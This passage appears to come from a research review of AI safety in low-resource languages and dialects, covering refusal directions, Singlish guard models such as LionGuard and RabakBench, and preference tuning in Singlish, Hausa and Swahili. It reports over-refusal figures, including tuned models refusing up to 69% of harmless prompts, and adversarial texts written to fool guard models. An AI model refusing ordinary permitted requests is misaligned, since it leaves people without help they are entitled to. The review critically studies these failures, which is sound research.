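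| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 |

Only the Belarusian direction was close to the English one. Directions from English and Belarusian affected refusal in other languages, while those from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in the language they came from. Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. This study did not test comprehension either, so the model may simply have understood little Bashkir.

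Models may have done better in Belarusian because it shares much of its vocabulary and grammar with Russian, in which they usually refuse well. Tajik is also close to a better-supported language, Persian, but it uses Cyrillic instead of the Arabic script. The poor result in Tajik suggests that script matters too, as it did when researchers put Bangla into Latin letters.

The most direct challenge to Oppong and colleagues is *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), by Aziz, Hanif and Koto. They tested 23 languages, including Swahili and Amharic, on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 88% of harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones. They refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low-resource group.

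Aziz and colleagues then scored every prompt along one direction they had derived from the ten high-resource languages. They measured how often a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. Most languages were above 85%, and even the weakest results were far above chance. In several of the languages above 85%, the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. In the low-resource languages, harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones, but lower than harmful prompts in languages such as English.

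This can be consistent with a low retained signal. In the two-number example, a prompt's score is its dot product with the English step, divided by the step's length, 5. The average scores in English are 1.4 for safe prompts and 6.4 for harmful ones. In the other language they are 1.2 and 1.6. If scores vary little within each group, they can still be used to separate harmful prompts from safe ones almost perfectly. But a model that refuses only above a score of 4 would never refuse in that language.

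The negative values in LoDNA are harder to reconcile with the results of Aziz and colleagues. In LoDNA, harmful prompts scored lower than safe ones for literal prompts in Amharic in both Llama and Qwen, and in Swahili in Qwen. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts scored higher in the same models and languages. They used different layers and a direction from ten languages instead of one, but another difference is that their harmless prompts were translations of a single set. Mismatched safe prompts are therefore a plausible cause of LoDNA's negative values.

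The study by Aziz and colleagues has a related weakness. Its harmful prompts come from safety tests and its harmless ones from a general instruction set, so the two sets may differ in style and subject in every language. A direction that reflected those differences would look like a signal for harm shared across languages. Paired prompts like those in *AfriGuard* would be a stricter test.

The evidence also doesn't fully support the title's claim about "action failures". The judge model was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of the 56% that were not refusals were probably non-answers. Low refusal rates on harmless prompts show that refusal was selective, but the off-topic replies that Akinode and colleagues recorded suggest that a model can respond to a harmless request without understanding it.

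Harm detection and refusal may also occur in different parts of a model. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a multilingual model in English and several Indian languages. In the middle layers, information about the prompt's language became much weaker, and the harm signal was shared across languages, though it was stronger in English. The change that produced a refusal came later and was nearly at right angles to the harm signal. If other models work this way, a measurement at layer 16 that compares harmful with safe prompts may capture the harm signal but miss a failure to turn it into a refusal.

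### Dialects and mixed text

These measurements mainly compare separate languages, and none covers Nigerian Pidgin or any dialect of English. The Belarusian result gives some reason to expect that varieties close to a well-supported language keep more of the refusal signal. That would fit the refusal rates in Pidgin, which stayed near the English level.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, tested how models respond to code-switched prompts, but the hidden-state results they report are for full translations.

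The closest evidence on dialect comes from Indonesia. Aziz and colleagues also used harmful prompts in formal Indonesian, colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages. Native speakers had written or edited the prompts, many of which were about local subjects such as religious tensions. The three models refused only 6% to 16% of these prompts. Yet their hidden states could be used to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. Classifiers given one harmful and one harmless example per variety did so with a balanced accuracy of about 90% in Qwen and Gemma and 71% in Llama (50% is chance).

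These averages cover all five varieties, so they do not isolate the effect of colloquial style. The harmless prompts were again translations of a general instruction set, so the classifiers may have relied on the difference in subject between harmful and harmless prompts. Some of the harmful prompts concern misinformation, and a good reply to those could correct the user instead of refusing, so the low refusal rates overstate how often the models failed.

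## Filters and tuning built for Singlish

Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) has worked on two ways to improve AI safety in Singlish. It built a guard model, LionGuard, from comments on local forums, and its researchers tuned a chat model to refuse harmful Singlish prompts. The second version of LionGuard scored far above most general guard models, though newer general models come close. The main test does not show how often each model blocks harmless messages. The tuning cut the chat model's toxic replies from 51% to 9%, but the model then refused almost every prompt that contained an offensive comment.

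### How Singlish misleads a general filter

Singlish is an English-based variety that draws on Malay, Tamil, Mandarin and other Chinese languages such as Hokkien. In *LionGuard*, Foo and Khoo (2024) class it as a creole and give the example of *chionging*, which joins a Chinese word for "rush" to the English ending *-ing*.

A filter trained on standard English can miss a Singlish insult because the word doesn't exist in standard English or has only an innocent meaning there. One slur for Indian nationals, for example, is the abbreviation of a trade agreement between Singapore and India. A filter can also mistake harmless language for harmful language. *Sabo*, from "sabotage", often just means a prank. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most guard models treat a Singlish phrase about jumping onto the train tracks as a serious sign of self-harm, while local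 annotators recognise it as a common expression of frustration. Haq and Saldías used their Singlish instruction only with harmless prompts, so their results provide no evidence about either error.

### How GovTech built LionGuard

Foo and Khoo started with 8.9 million comments from 2020 to 2023, taken from three Singapore sections of Reddit and a HardwareZone forum notorious in Singapore for misogynistic and xenophobic posts. Few of the comments were unsafe, partly because moderators delete the worst ones. The researchers therefore took 69,000 comments from threads that covered controversial topics or contained offensive words, and another 69,000 from the rest.

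The researchers defined seven categories of harm, drawing on American companies' lists and Singapore's codes for online content. Three language models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and PaLM 2) then labelled every comment. The prompt included explanations of offensive Singlish terms, labelled examples and an instruction to give a reason with each label. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Llama 2, because it labelled nearly every comment unsafe. They trained the safe/unsafe classifier only on the 99,597 comments on which the three models agreed.

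To check these labels, 95 crowdworkers who understood Singlish labelled about 12,000 of the comments, with three people per comment. All three agreed on whether a comment was safe for only 52.9% of the comments. On the 3,332 comments where the three people agreed with each other and the three models did too, the people and the models gave the same label 94% of the time. Those comments were only 28% of the sample and were probably the easiest to label. The workers earned 0.20 Singapore dollars per label, so three human labels for all 138,000 comments would have cost about 83,000 dollars in pay.

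LionGuard uses an embedding model to turn each comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier to turn those numbers into a safety score. Foo and Khoo compared LionGuard with other filters on comments they had held back from training. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a filter finds unsafe texts without flagging safe ones. LionGuard scored 0.82, OpenAI's moderation service 0.68, Google's Perspective 0.59 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.46.

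At the usual threshold, LionGuard caught 81% of the unsafe comments and OpenAI's service caught 56%. But 37% of the comments LionGuard flagged were safe, compared with 26% for OpenAI. The comparison favours LionGuard because the same three language models labelled both its training data and the test data.

### A smaller training set for LionGuard 2

In *LionGuard 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the filter with about 70% less training data. They used 20,333 forum comments, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as questions to a chatbot, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. Three newer language models labelled the texts, and the researchers again discarded those on which the models disagreed.

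Safe texts made up 87% of the final dataset, and most of them are probably in Singlish because most of the data comes from forum comments. The classifier is therefore unlikely to learn to treat Singlish itself as a sign of harm. A guard model trained mainly on hateful Pidgin posts would lack this protection.

LionGuard 2 adds a classifier of 0.85 million parameters to an OpenAI embedding model. Retraining the classifier takes less than two minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas fine-tuning the much larger Llama Guard 3 in a pilot took 16 hours on a specialised chip. The fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 did about as well as LionGuard 2 on the team's own test and 4 points better on a separate Singlish test. *AfriGuard*'s small guard model also performed nearly as well as much larger ones.

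The choice of training text mattered much more. Training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for public English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together. Adding machine translations in Malay and Tamil to the Singlish training data lowered the score on a Tamil test from 51 to 23. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translation model removed or misinterpreted some of the insults.

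On the team's own test of about 13,300 comments and rewritten questions, LionGuard 2 had an F1 score of 77. The best general filter, from Amazon, scored 57, OpenAI's service scored 55, and an updated version of the first LionGuard scored 54. The first LionGuard had clearly beaten OpenAI's service in 2024, but the updated version no longer did. Newer slang could be part of the reason, because the team had split its data by date. OpenAI had also upgraded its service, and GovTech had changed its harm categories.

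### RabakBench and its labels

Chua and colleagues built a separate Singlish test, RabakBench, which contains 1,341 Singlish texts, each translated into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Some are forum comments, and others are comments recast as requests. Language models wrote the remaining 293 to fool five existing guard models, including the first LionGuard, and a human reviewer removed any that made no sense or did not fit local usage.

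To choose which language models would label the data, the researchers had six people fluent in Singlish label 50 texts. They then left out one person at a time and checked whether a model agreed with the other five at least as well as that person did. Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best, and their agreement with the human consensus was substantial (Cohen's kappa of 0.68 to 0.72). These three models then labelled the whole set by majority vote. Fifty texts are a small sample for checking six categories of harm, four of which have two levels of severity.

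The labelling instructions also conflict with the researchers' own view of harmless speech. They use a sentence containing the phrase about the train tracks as an example of suicidal thoughts, and they class a swear word about a long queue as misconduct. A guard model that correctly recognised these as ordinary complaints could therefore lose points.

Language professionals chose or wrote 20 reference translations per language over three rounds. GPT-4o mini used these examples to translate the full set, and human raters scored 200 of its translations per language on a scale of 1 to 5.

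| Language | Machine translations | Reference translations |
|---|---|---|
| Malay | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Chinese | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Tamil | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Each translation kept the label of the Singlish original. If a Tamil version lost the insult, a guard model that correctly let it through would still be marked wrong. Low scores in Tamil therefore partly reflect bad translations.

### Comparing the guard models

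The next table gives F1 scores on the Singlish texts. The figures for the two LionGuards and OpenAI come from Tan and colleagues, and the rest from Chua and colleagues.

| Guard model | F1 |
|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 82 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79 |
| WildGuard 7B | 79 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 61 |
| LionGuard 1.1 | 58 |
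| Perspective | 38 |

LionGuard 2 had two advantages. The same three models labelled its training data and RabakBench, and it was not one of the five filters that the 293 adversarial texts were meant to fool. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard still came within about 6 points of LionGuard 2 using only RabakBench's harm categories as its written policy.

WildGuard's gap between English and Singlish also looks smaller than the paper suggests. It scored 86 on English tests and 79 on the Singlish part of RabakBench. Chua and colleagues compare the 86 with its RabakBench average of 47, but that average covers four languages and includes scores of 39 in Malay and 2 in Tamil.

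A larger problem is that 76.6% of the RabakBench texts are unsafe, and the F1 score here covers only the unsafe class. A filter that flagged every text would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 76.6%:

F1 = 2 × 0.766 × 1 ÷ (0.766 + 1) = 0.87

This score is almost the same as LionGuard 2's. A score of 88 could come from a filter that catches 79% of the unsafe texts and never flags a safe one, or from one that catches all the unsafe texts but also flags 88% of the safe ones. The published scores don't show which is closer to the truth. Reporting the share of safe texts that each filter flags would show this.

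The team's own test may be better evidence. If 87% of its texts are safe, as in the training data, a filter that flagged every text would score only 23 on it, while LionGuard 2 scored 77.

### Tuning a chat model on Singlish

A filter doesn't change the chatbot's behaviour. In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) instead tuned the model itself. They used SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to Southeast Asian languages. SEA-Lion had no explicit safety training of its own.

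The researchers put comments from the LionGuard collection into 21 conversational templates, such as a request to continue a chat between two Singaporeans. For prompts with unsafe comments, GPT-4o used a list of harmful Singlish terms to help write refusals, which served as good examples, and SEA-Lion's original replies served as bad examples. For prompts with safe comments, SEA-Lion's own replies served as good examples. Each training method used 25,000 samples.

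The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with two forms of preference tuning that need no separate reward model. Both use the score that Mire and colleagues calculated for directly tuned chat models, here called r, which is higher the more probable tuning has made an answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, and it widens the distance between their scores:

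loss = −log σ( β × (r of preferred answer − r of rejected answer) )

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. It compares the score with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from its starting point:

loss for a good answer = 1 − σ( β × (r − z) )

loss for a bad answer = 1 − σ( β × (z − r) )

The constant β sets how strongly the loss changes with the difference between an answer's score and z, and the researchers used 0.1. If z is 2, a good answer with a score of 12 has a loss of 0.27, and a bad answer with the same score has a loss of 0.73. KTO can therefore learn from a helpful reply to a harmless prompt without a worse reply for comparison.

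The tuned models then responded to 12,500 unsafe and 12,500 safe prompts. LionGuard checked the replies for toxicity, while a second classifier and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" identified refusals.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SEA-Lion) | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
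| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 8.1% | 99.4% | 24.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then KTO on unsafe prompts only | 8.4% | 99.3% | 30.6% |

Lim and colleagues recommend fine-tuning followed by KTO, and they claim in their abstract that this reduced toxicity by 99%. Measured toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a reduction of 83%. The 99% figure matches the refusal rate.

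The toxicity and refusal rates for the recommended model also add up to more than 100%, so at least 8.3% of the replies must have counted as both toxic and a refusal. That is nearly all of the remaining toxicity. LionGuard may have flagged refusals that repeated the offensive words, or the model may have refused and then continued the conversation anyway. If the first explanation is right, the tuning worked better than it appears. Native speakers could tell which happened by reading a few hundred of these replies.

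Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning. Adding KTO lowered the toxicity rate and raised the refusal rate on unsafe prompts by about one percentage point each, and hardly changed how often the model refused safe prompts. The results don't show that KTO is better than DPO in itself, because DPO was trained only on unsafe prompts. When KTO was too, the model refused 30.6% of safe prompts, compared with 24.0% for DPO. The safe examples seem to have prevented over-refusal. Researchers could probably give DPO the same benefit by pairing each helpful reply to a safe prompt with an unnecessary refusal.

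### Effects on helpfulness

A 99.6% refusal rate on the unsafe prompts may not be a good result. The original model answered at least 40% of them without producing anything LionGuard classified as toxic. After tuning, it refused nearly all of those too. Many of them contain an offensive comment inside an ordinary request for a reply, so the tuned model might also refuse to explain a slur or help someone respond to abuse. The 1% refusal rate on safe prompts does not rule this out, because those prompts contain harmless comments about topics like salaries and the sunrise.

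Scores changed little on five of the six English tests of general ability that Lim and colleagues ran. On the sixth, which measures how well a model follows instructions, the recommended model's score fell from 78.7 to 71.5. KTO without prior fine-tuning raised the original score slightly, to 79.9, so the fine-tuning probably caused the drop. The researchers did not test helpfulness in Singlish.

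The tuning also reduced toxic replies in English, from 19.5% to 5.9% on ToxiGen, a set of English statements about minority groups. Developers usually work in the other direction, training in standard English and hoping that the effect reaches other varieties.

### Upkeep and reach of a local filter

LionGuard 2 is much easier to update than a tuned chat model, but each new version still needs recent comments and reliable labels. Foo and Khoo warn that their filter may become less effective as Singlish changes. A new slur can come from a news story, as the one based on the trade agreement did.

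The filter also depends on a foreign company, OpenAI. If OpenAI changed the embedding model, Tan and colleagues would have to retrain and retest the filter. The best of the five alternative models they tried scored 64 on the Singlish texts in RabakBench, 24 points lower than OpenAI's.

In 2025, GovTech was running LionGuard 2 on AI Guardian, a platform for government services, where it can check both a user's message and the chatbot's reply. Only internal government applications can use that service. Outside developers can download the classifier for research and public-interest purposes, but it does not protect Singaporeans who use commercial chatbots without it. Tan and colleagues report no error rates from live use.

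A local filter also applies local standards, which not everyone will share. The first LionGuard's definition of hate included attacks based on sexual orientation. RabakBench's instructions class them as insults because its list of protected traits, taken from Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, does not include sexuality. The text still counts as unsafe, but a service that punishes hate more severely than insults would punish it less under RabakBench's categories.

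### Prospects for a Nigerian Pidgin filter

A team in Nigeria could copy much of GovTech's method. LionGuard 2's training set contained only about 20,000 local comments, and the web already has about 25,000 sentences in everyday Naija. But much of that text comes from Wikipedia biographies, which contain few insults or threats. GovTech had millions of forum comments to search, and the Nigerian team would need a similar source, probably social media.

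Singlish also had more groundwork in place, since researchers had already built tools for analysing its sentiment and grammar. Pidgin has at least two written forms and no standard spelling, so a team would have to decide which form to collect. Varied spelling may be manageable, since random misspellings and punctuation changes lowered LionGuard 2's F1 score by only 1.5 points. But regular Pidgin spellings such as *sopos* are a different kind of variation and would need their own test.

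Labelling Pidgin text could be harder, because GovTech's method relies on language models that recognise insults and sarcasm, and GPT-5.5 identified the right emotion in only 7 of 16 Pidgin examples. Native speakers would have to check more than 50 texts before anyone could trust the labels.

Singapore also had a public agency that paid for the work, employed the researchers and ran a platform where the result could be installed. It is unclear who would fill that role for Pidgin. Even for Hausa, which has far more written text than Pidgin, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) built its training data by translating English prompts instead of collecting local ones.

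An easier first step would be to give a policy-reading guard model such as gpt-oss-safeguard a list of harms specific to Nigeria and a glossary of Pidgin insults, then test it on several hundred real messages, most of them harmless. If it missed few threats and rarely blocked ordinary Pidgin, a separate filter might not be worth maintaining.

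## Safety training in Hausa with translated data

Few teams have millions of local comments to train on, as GovTech did for Singlish. Lemofouet and colleagues instead translated English safety data into Hausa. Their dataset, HausaSafeLM, from October 2026, has 10,000 translated examples, and human editors corrected 3,000 of them. They used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. Fine-tuning on all the data made the model's replies to harmful prompts more fluent. The study can't show that the training made the model safer, because the untuned model already had a perfect safety score.

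### Translating and correcting the data

The English source, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains about 70,000 prompts, each with two answers and labels for 19 categories of harm. Filtering left about 10,000 examples, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. Google Translate translated the three parts separately.

The editors corrected their 3,000 examples in four steps. First, they fixed the grammar and unidiomatic phrases. Second, they checked the meaning. Machine translation had softened harmful language, so they restored the harmful intent of the rejected answers and made sure that each preferred answer was a refusal. Third, they adjusted the formality to match how people write. Fourth, they replaced Western organisations and scenarios with local ones.

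If translation turns a harmful answer into vague advice, it removes most of the contrast between the two answers that preference tuning learns from. If translation softens the prompt instead, a model trained to refuse it can learn to refuse harmless requests, such as the Malay request to copy handwriting, which was about forgery in English.

Some Western content remained. One of the study's test prompts, about shoplifting, names the American chain Bath & Body Works. The test prompts came from both the corrected and the uncorrected data, so an editor may never have seen this one.

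Lemofouet and colleagues dropped copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse from their harm categories as either specific to the West or not prominent among Hausa speakers. This is hard to justify for privacy and white-collar crime, since a stalker can ask for someone's address in Hausa and an official can ask how to hide a bribe. The dataset still covers some fraud under economic crime, but the test prompts leave out the same four categories, so the results could not reveal a weakness in those areas.

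Translation also cannot add harms that the English data lacks. The instructions for the study's judge model list local concerns, including conflict between herders and farmers, extremism linked to Boko Haram, false claims about traditional medicine and incitement to electoral violence. The training data would cover these only where an editor added them while localising an example.

### Fine-tuning and direct preference optimization

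The team first used supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the preferred answer and does not use the rejected one. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses both answers and was one of the methods tested on Singlish.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from the usual goal of preference tuning, a high reward without much drift from a reference model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the model that best meets this goal gives the answer the probability

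π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) ÷ β ) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward and β sets the penalty for drifting. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π(y | x) ÷ π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Z(x) is very expensive to calculate, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when one reward is subtracted from another. Putting the difference between the two rewards into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss, written out here with y⁺ as the preferred answer and y⁻ as the rejected one:

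loss = −log σ( β × log( π(y⁺ | x) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − β × log( π(y⁻ | x) ÷ π_ref(y⁻ | x) ) )

Pairs that the model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

In an invented example of how this differs from fine-tuning, the reference model assigns a probability of 2% to a refusal and 1% to a harmful answer, and β is 1 for simplicity.

| | Refusal | Harmful answer | Fine-tuning loss | DPO loss |
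|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 1% | 3.91 | 0.69 |
| Model A | 4% | 0.5% | 3.22 | 0.22 |
| Model B | 1% | 0.125% | 4.61 | 0.22 |

Model A has a lower fine-tuning loss than the reference model, and model B has a higher one. DPO scores A and B the same because the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's has quadrupled in both. But in model B the refusal is only half as likely as in the reference model. Other replies take up nearly 99% of model B's probability, and the DPO formula does not measure whether they are in good Hausa.

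### A perfect score before training

Lemofouet and colleagues tested five versions of the model on 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones. A single judge model, Google's Gemini, scored every reply. For quality, a reply earned 1 point if Gemini rated it high, half a point for medium and nothing for low. The table shows the averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Version | Harmful prompts: judged safe | Harmful prompts: quality | Harmless prompts: refused | Harmless prompts: helpfulness | Harmless prompts: quality |
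|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 2.1 | 9.6% | 25.6 | 16.5 |
| Fine-tuned on corrected data | 100% | 23.8 | 40.5% | 18.0 | 20.3 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 2.3 | 11.0% | 25.5 | 14.3 |
| Fine-tuned on all data | 100% | 35.0 | 24.5% | 26.0 | 26.8 |
| The same, then DPO | 100% | 3.6 | 11.0% | 23.5 | 13.3 |

The researchers say that they have yet to confirm the last column against their raw logs for the four trained versions.

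They call the first column a refusal rate, but they told Gemini to label a reply safe if it refused, redirected the user or gave harmless information. Many of the untuned model's replies were probably non-answers. The model refused neither of the study's two example harmful prompts. It described the shop in one reply and repeated words from the prompt in the other. Gemini rated 96.2% of the untuned model's replies to harmful prompts as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model seemed safe because its Hausa was too weak to produce harmful content, much as Anyanwu and colleagues found for several models in Yoruba.

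Every version scored 100%, so training could not raise the score. The score also depends on the judge, Gemini, which labelled none of the 2,500 replies unsafe. In one of those replies, the model told the user not to steal and then offered suggestions that the researchers describe as workarounds. The judge in the institutes' joint test made similar mistakes. Lemofouet and colleagues could test Gemini on the rejected answers in the corrected data, which their editors had made sure were harmful. If Gemini labelled many of those safe, the perfect scores would be very weak evidence of safety.

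Fine-tuning greatly improved fluency, but the model had almost none to begin with. Even the version trained on all the data gave low-quality replies to about 55% of the harmful prompts. Gemini also rated some poor replies as high quality. In one highly rated refusal, the model told the user, roughly, to "avoid something good". When another user asked what *dahu* is, a food made from millet, the model answered in fluent Hausa that it is an organisation that looks after animals, and Gemini rated the answer high quality and helpful. Ratings by native speakers would show how much of the improvement is real.

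### Harmless prompts and preference tuning

According to the table, DPO cut refusals of harmless prompts from 24.5% to 11% in the version trained on all the data. But the refusal and helpfulness figures contradict each other. Gemini labelled each reply as helpful, partly helpful or refused, and a partly helpful reply earned half a point. If 11% were refusals, the other 89% were at least partly helpful, so the helpfulness score should be at least 44.5. The reported score is 23.5, and all the other rows have the same problem.

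Gemini was instructed to count unhelpful non-answers as refusals, along with explicit refusals. If the helpfulness scores are right and every reply had a label, each version refused or gave a non-answer to at least 48% of the harmless prompts. The lower figures in the refusal column may count only explicit refusals, or Gemini may have failed to label many replies. The fall from 24.5% to 11% is therefore weak evidence that DPO reduced over-refusal.

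The versions tuned with DPO also closely resemble the untuned model, scoring within about 3 points of it on every measure. Some of their replies begin with almost the same words, and all three models answered the question about *dahu* in Chinese. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to DPO itself, which rewards a preference for one answer over another rather than good Hausa. Model B shows that DPO's formula allows this. But DPO was supposed to start from the fine-tuned model and penalise drift from it, so there is no obvious reason for it to bring back the untuned model's wording.

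A technical error could explain the similarity better. The team used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores the learned changes in small additional matrices. If the program did not load the matrices from fine-tuning before DPO began, or left them out during testing, most of the fine-tuning would be lost. The published results are not enough to confirm this. In the Singlish experiment, refusals persisted when DPO followed fine-tuning, so DPO does not necessarily undo fine-tuning.

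The comparison between corrected and uncorrected data is also unclear. Adding the 7,000 uncorrected examples improved the fine-tuned model on every measure that had room to improve, but it also more than tripled the amount of data. Measuring the effect of the corrections would require training one model on the 3,000 examples before correction and another on the same examples after correction.

They suggest that the larger set helped because its wording was more varied. Another possibility is that more of its preferred answers gave harmless advice instead of refusing, since no editor had checked that they were refusals. That could explain why the model fine-tuned only on corrected data refused so many harmless prompts. Adding ordinary Hausa questions with useful answers would probably reduce over-refusal, as safe examples did in Singlish. *AfriGuard*'s fine-tuning also used harmless prompts.

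For DPO, the extra data made almost no difference. Lemofouet and colleagues say the uncorrected pairs contain two safe answers of different quality, which do little to teach a model to tell safe answers from harmful ones. They could have used the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF to select only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, as another team did with the same source and Qwen model.

### Training on translated prompts alone

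That team (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 2,835 such pairs in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*. They translated only the prompts, into nine languages including Swahili, and kept the answers in English. This avoids the cost of translating and correcting answers, and it avoids training the model on badly translated answers.

Their method adds a consistency loss to DPO. For each prompt, the model computes a hidden state in every language, and the loss is low when these hidden states point in the same direction. The researchers scale a projection of each hidden state to length 1, place the results side by side in a matrix and calculate its singular values, which measure how strongly the columns line up along different directions. With s₁ as the largest value, the loss for one prompt is

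loss = −log( exp(s₁ ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ ÷ τ) )

where the sum covers all the singular values and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences between them. With two languages and τ set to 1, hidden states at right angles have singular values of 1 and 1 and a loss of 0.69. If they point the same way, the values are √2 and 0, and the loss is 0.22. This pushes the model to process a Swahili prompt much as it processes the English one, so that training on English refusals also affects Swahili.

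The table gives the Swahili results on two tests, one with 180 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other with the set of 315 harmful prompts by Deng and colleagues. The *MPO* method is meant to make a model favour the safe answer as strongly in other languages as in English.

| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF: judged safe | Deng and colleagues' prompts: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 30.8% |
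| DPO in English | 7.2% | 25.1% |
| *MPO* | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| DPO with consistency loss | 92.8% | 0.6% |

DPO in English barely changed the results in Swahili, while adding the consistency loss greatly improved both scores. The results in the *MPO* row depend heavily on the scoring, with the model looking almost completely unsafe on the first test and almost perfectly safe on the second. GPT-4o judged both tests, but its instructions for the first also asked it to reward replies that were helpful and followed instructions. For the second, it judged only whether a reply contained unsafe content, so incoherent Swahili could fail the first test and pass the second.

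The scoring rules probably also explain much of the difference between Hausa and Swahili. The untuned Qwen model was judged safe on 100% of harmful prompts in Hausa and 6.1% in Swahili, although both sets of prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF.

Neither test of the consistency loss includes harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything could score very well on both. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test in 14 languages fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues describe the method as transferring safety to Swahili and Yoruba, but Yoruba appears only in the knowledge test.

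Training on English answers can also change the language a model replies in. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 12 European languages, found that English-only preference tuning made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reply in the user's language much less often, with the rate falling by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A 70-billion-parameter version almost always replied in the user's language. A small model trained the same way might refuse a Swahili speaker in English.

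### Better translations and more natural answers

Another option is to improve the translations. Paul, Kamath and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B translate English training data into Hindi but leave code, links, formulas and formatting unchanged (*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, 2025). They fine-tuned a small Hindi model on 200,000 English examples plus different amounts of this Hindi data, and compared the results with those from training on Google's translations.

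With 60,000 filtered Hindi examples, the model solved 42.2% of a set of maths problems when Llama had translated the data and 38.4% when Google had. With 200,000 unfiltered Hindi examples, the model trained on Google's translations did better on maths, instruction following and conversation. The advantage of selective translation was therefore less consistent than Paul and colleagues claim.

Paul and colleagues did not test safety behaviour. In their study, "selective" translation means leaving parts of a text in English, but Lemofouet and colleagues cite it as evidence that translating only high-risk safety examples improves safety in Hindi. Paul and colleagues translated their safety examples, about 5% of the data, with Google's translation service instead of the new method, because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. A team translating safety data into Hausa could face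 the same obstacle and would still need editors to check for softened wording.

Even an accurate translation can read unnaturally, and a model trained on it may learn to write that way. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) avoided translated answers in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. They took a model with extensive pre-training in Norwegian, briefly trained it to follow instructions in English, then had it write its own answers to translated prompts. A judge model scored the answers, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. Five native speakers judged this model more fluent than one fine-tuned on translated answers in 67.5% of comparisons.

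This would be difficult to copy in Hausa with Qwen2.5. The method depends on a model that already writes the language well, and nearly all of Qwen's Hausa replies to harmful prompts were low quality. The model would first need pre-training on more Hausa text. Shen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with Llama 2.

### A guard model that gives reasons

A guard model can block harmful prompts without having to write a fluent refusal. In *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter guard model from 1,000 English examples. It writes a short rationale, then labels the prompt safe or unsafe. It is a classifier and does not answer users, although Lemofouet and colleagues describe it as a model that explains itself before refusing.

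The training had three stages. The researchers first trained the model on rationales written by DeepSeek V3, a much larger model. The model then generated its own answers and was rewarded for correct labels and for rationales of a suitable length with little repetition. Finally, the researchers translated the examples into five languages and looked for prompts the model had judged correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They trained it to prefer the correct rationale, using the DPO loss plus a term that limits changes in its behaviour on examples it already handled well.

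On ToxicChat, a set of user messages to a chatbot, the finished model had an F1 score of 84 in English and 74 in both Bengali and Hindi. The last stage contributed little to the Bengali and Hindi scores, raising them by between 0.1 and 1.3 points on the two tests for which Chen and colleagues report separate results. Ordinary DPO at that stage lowered the ToxicChat score in Chinese from 81 to 74, so the added term protected the model's performance in a language it already handled well.

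### Use with dialects and creoles

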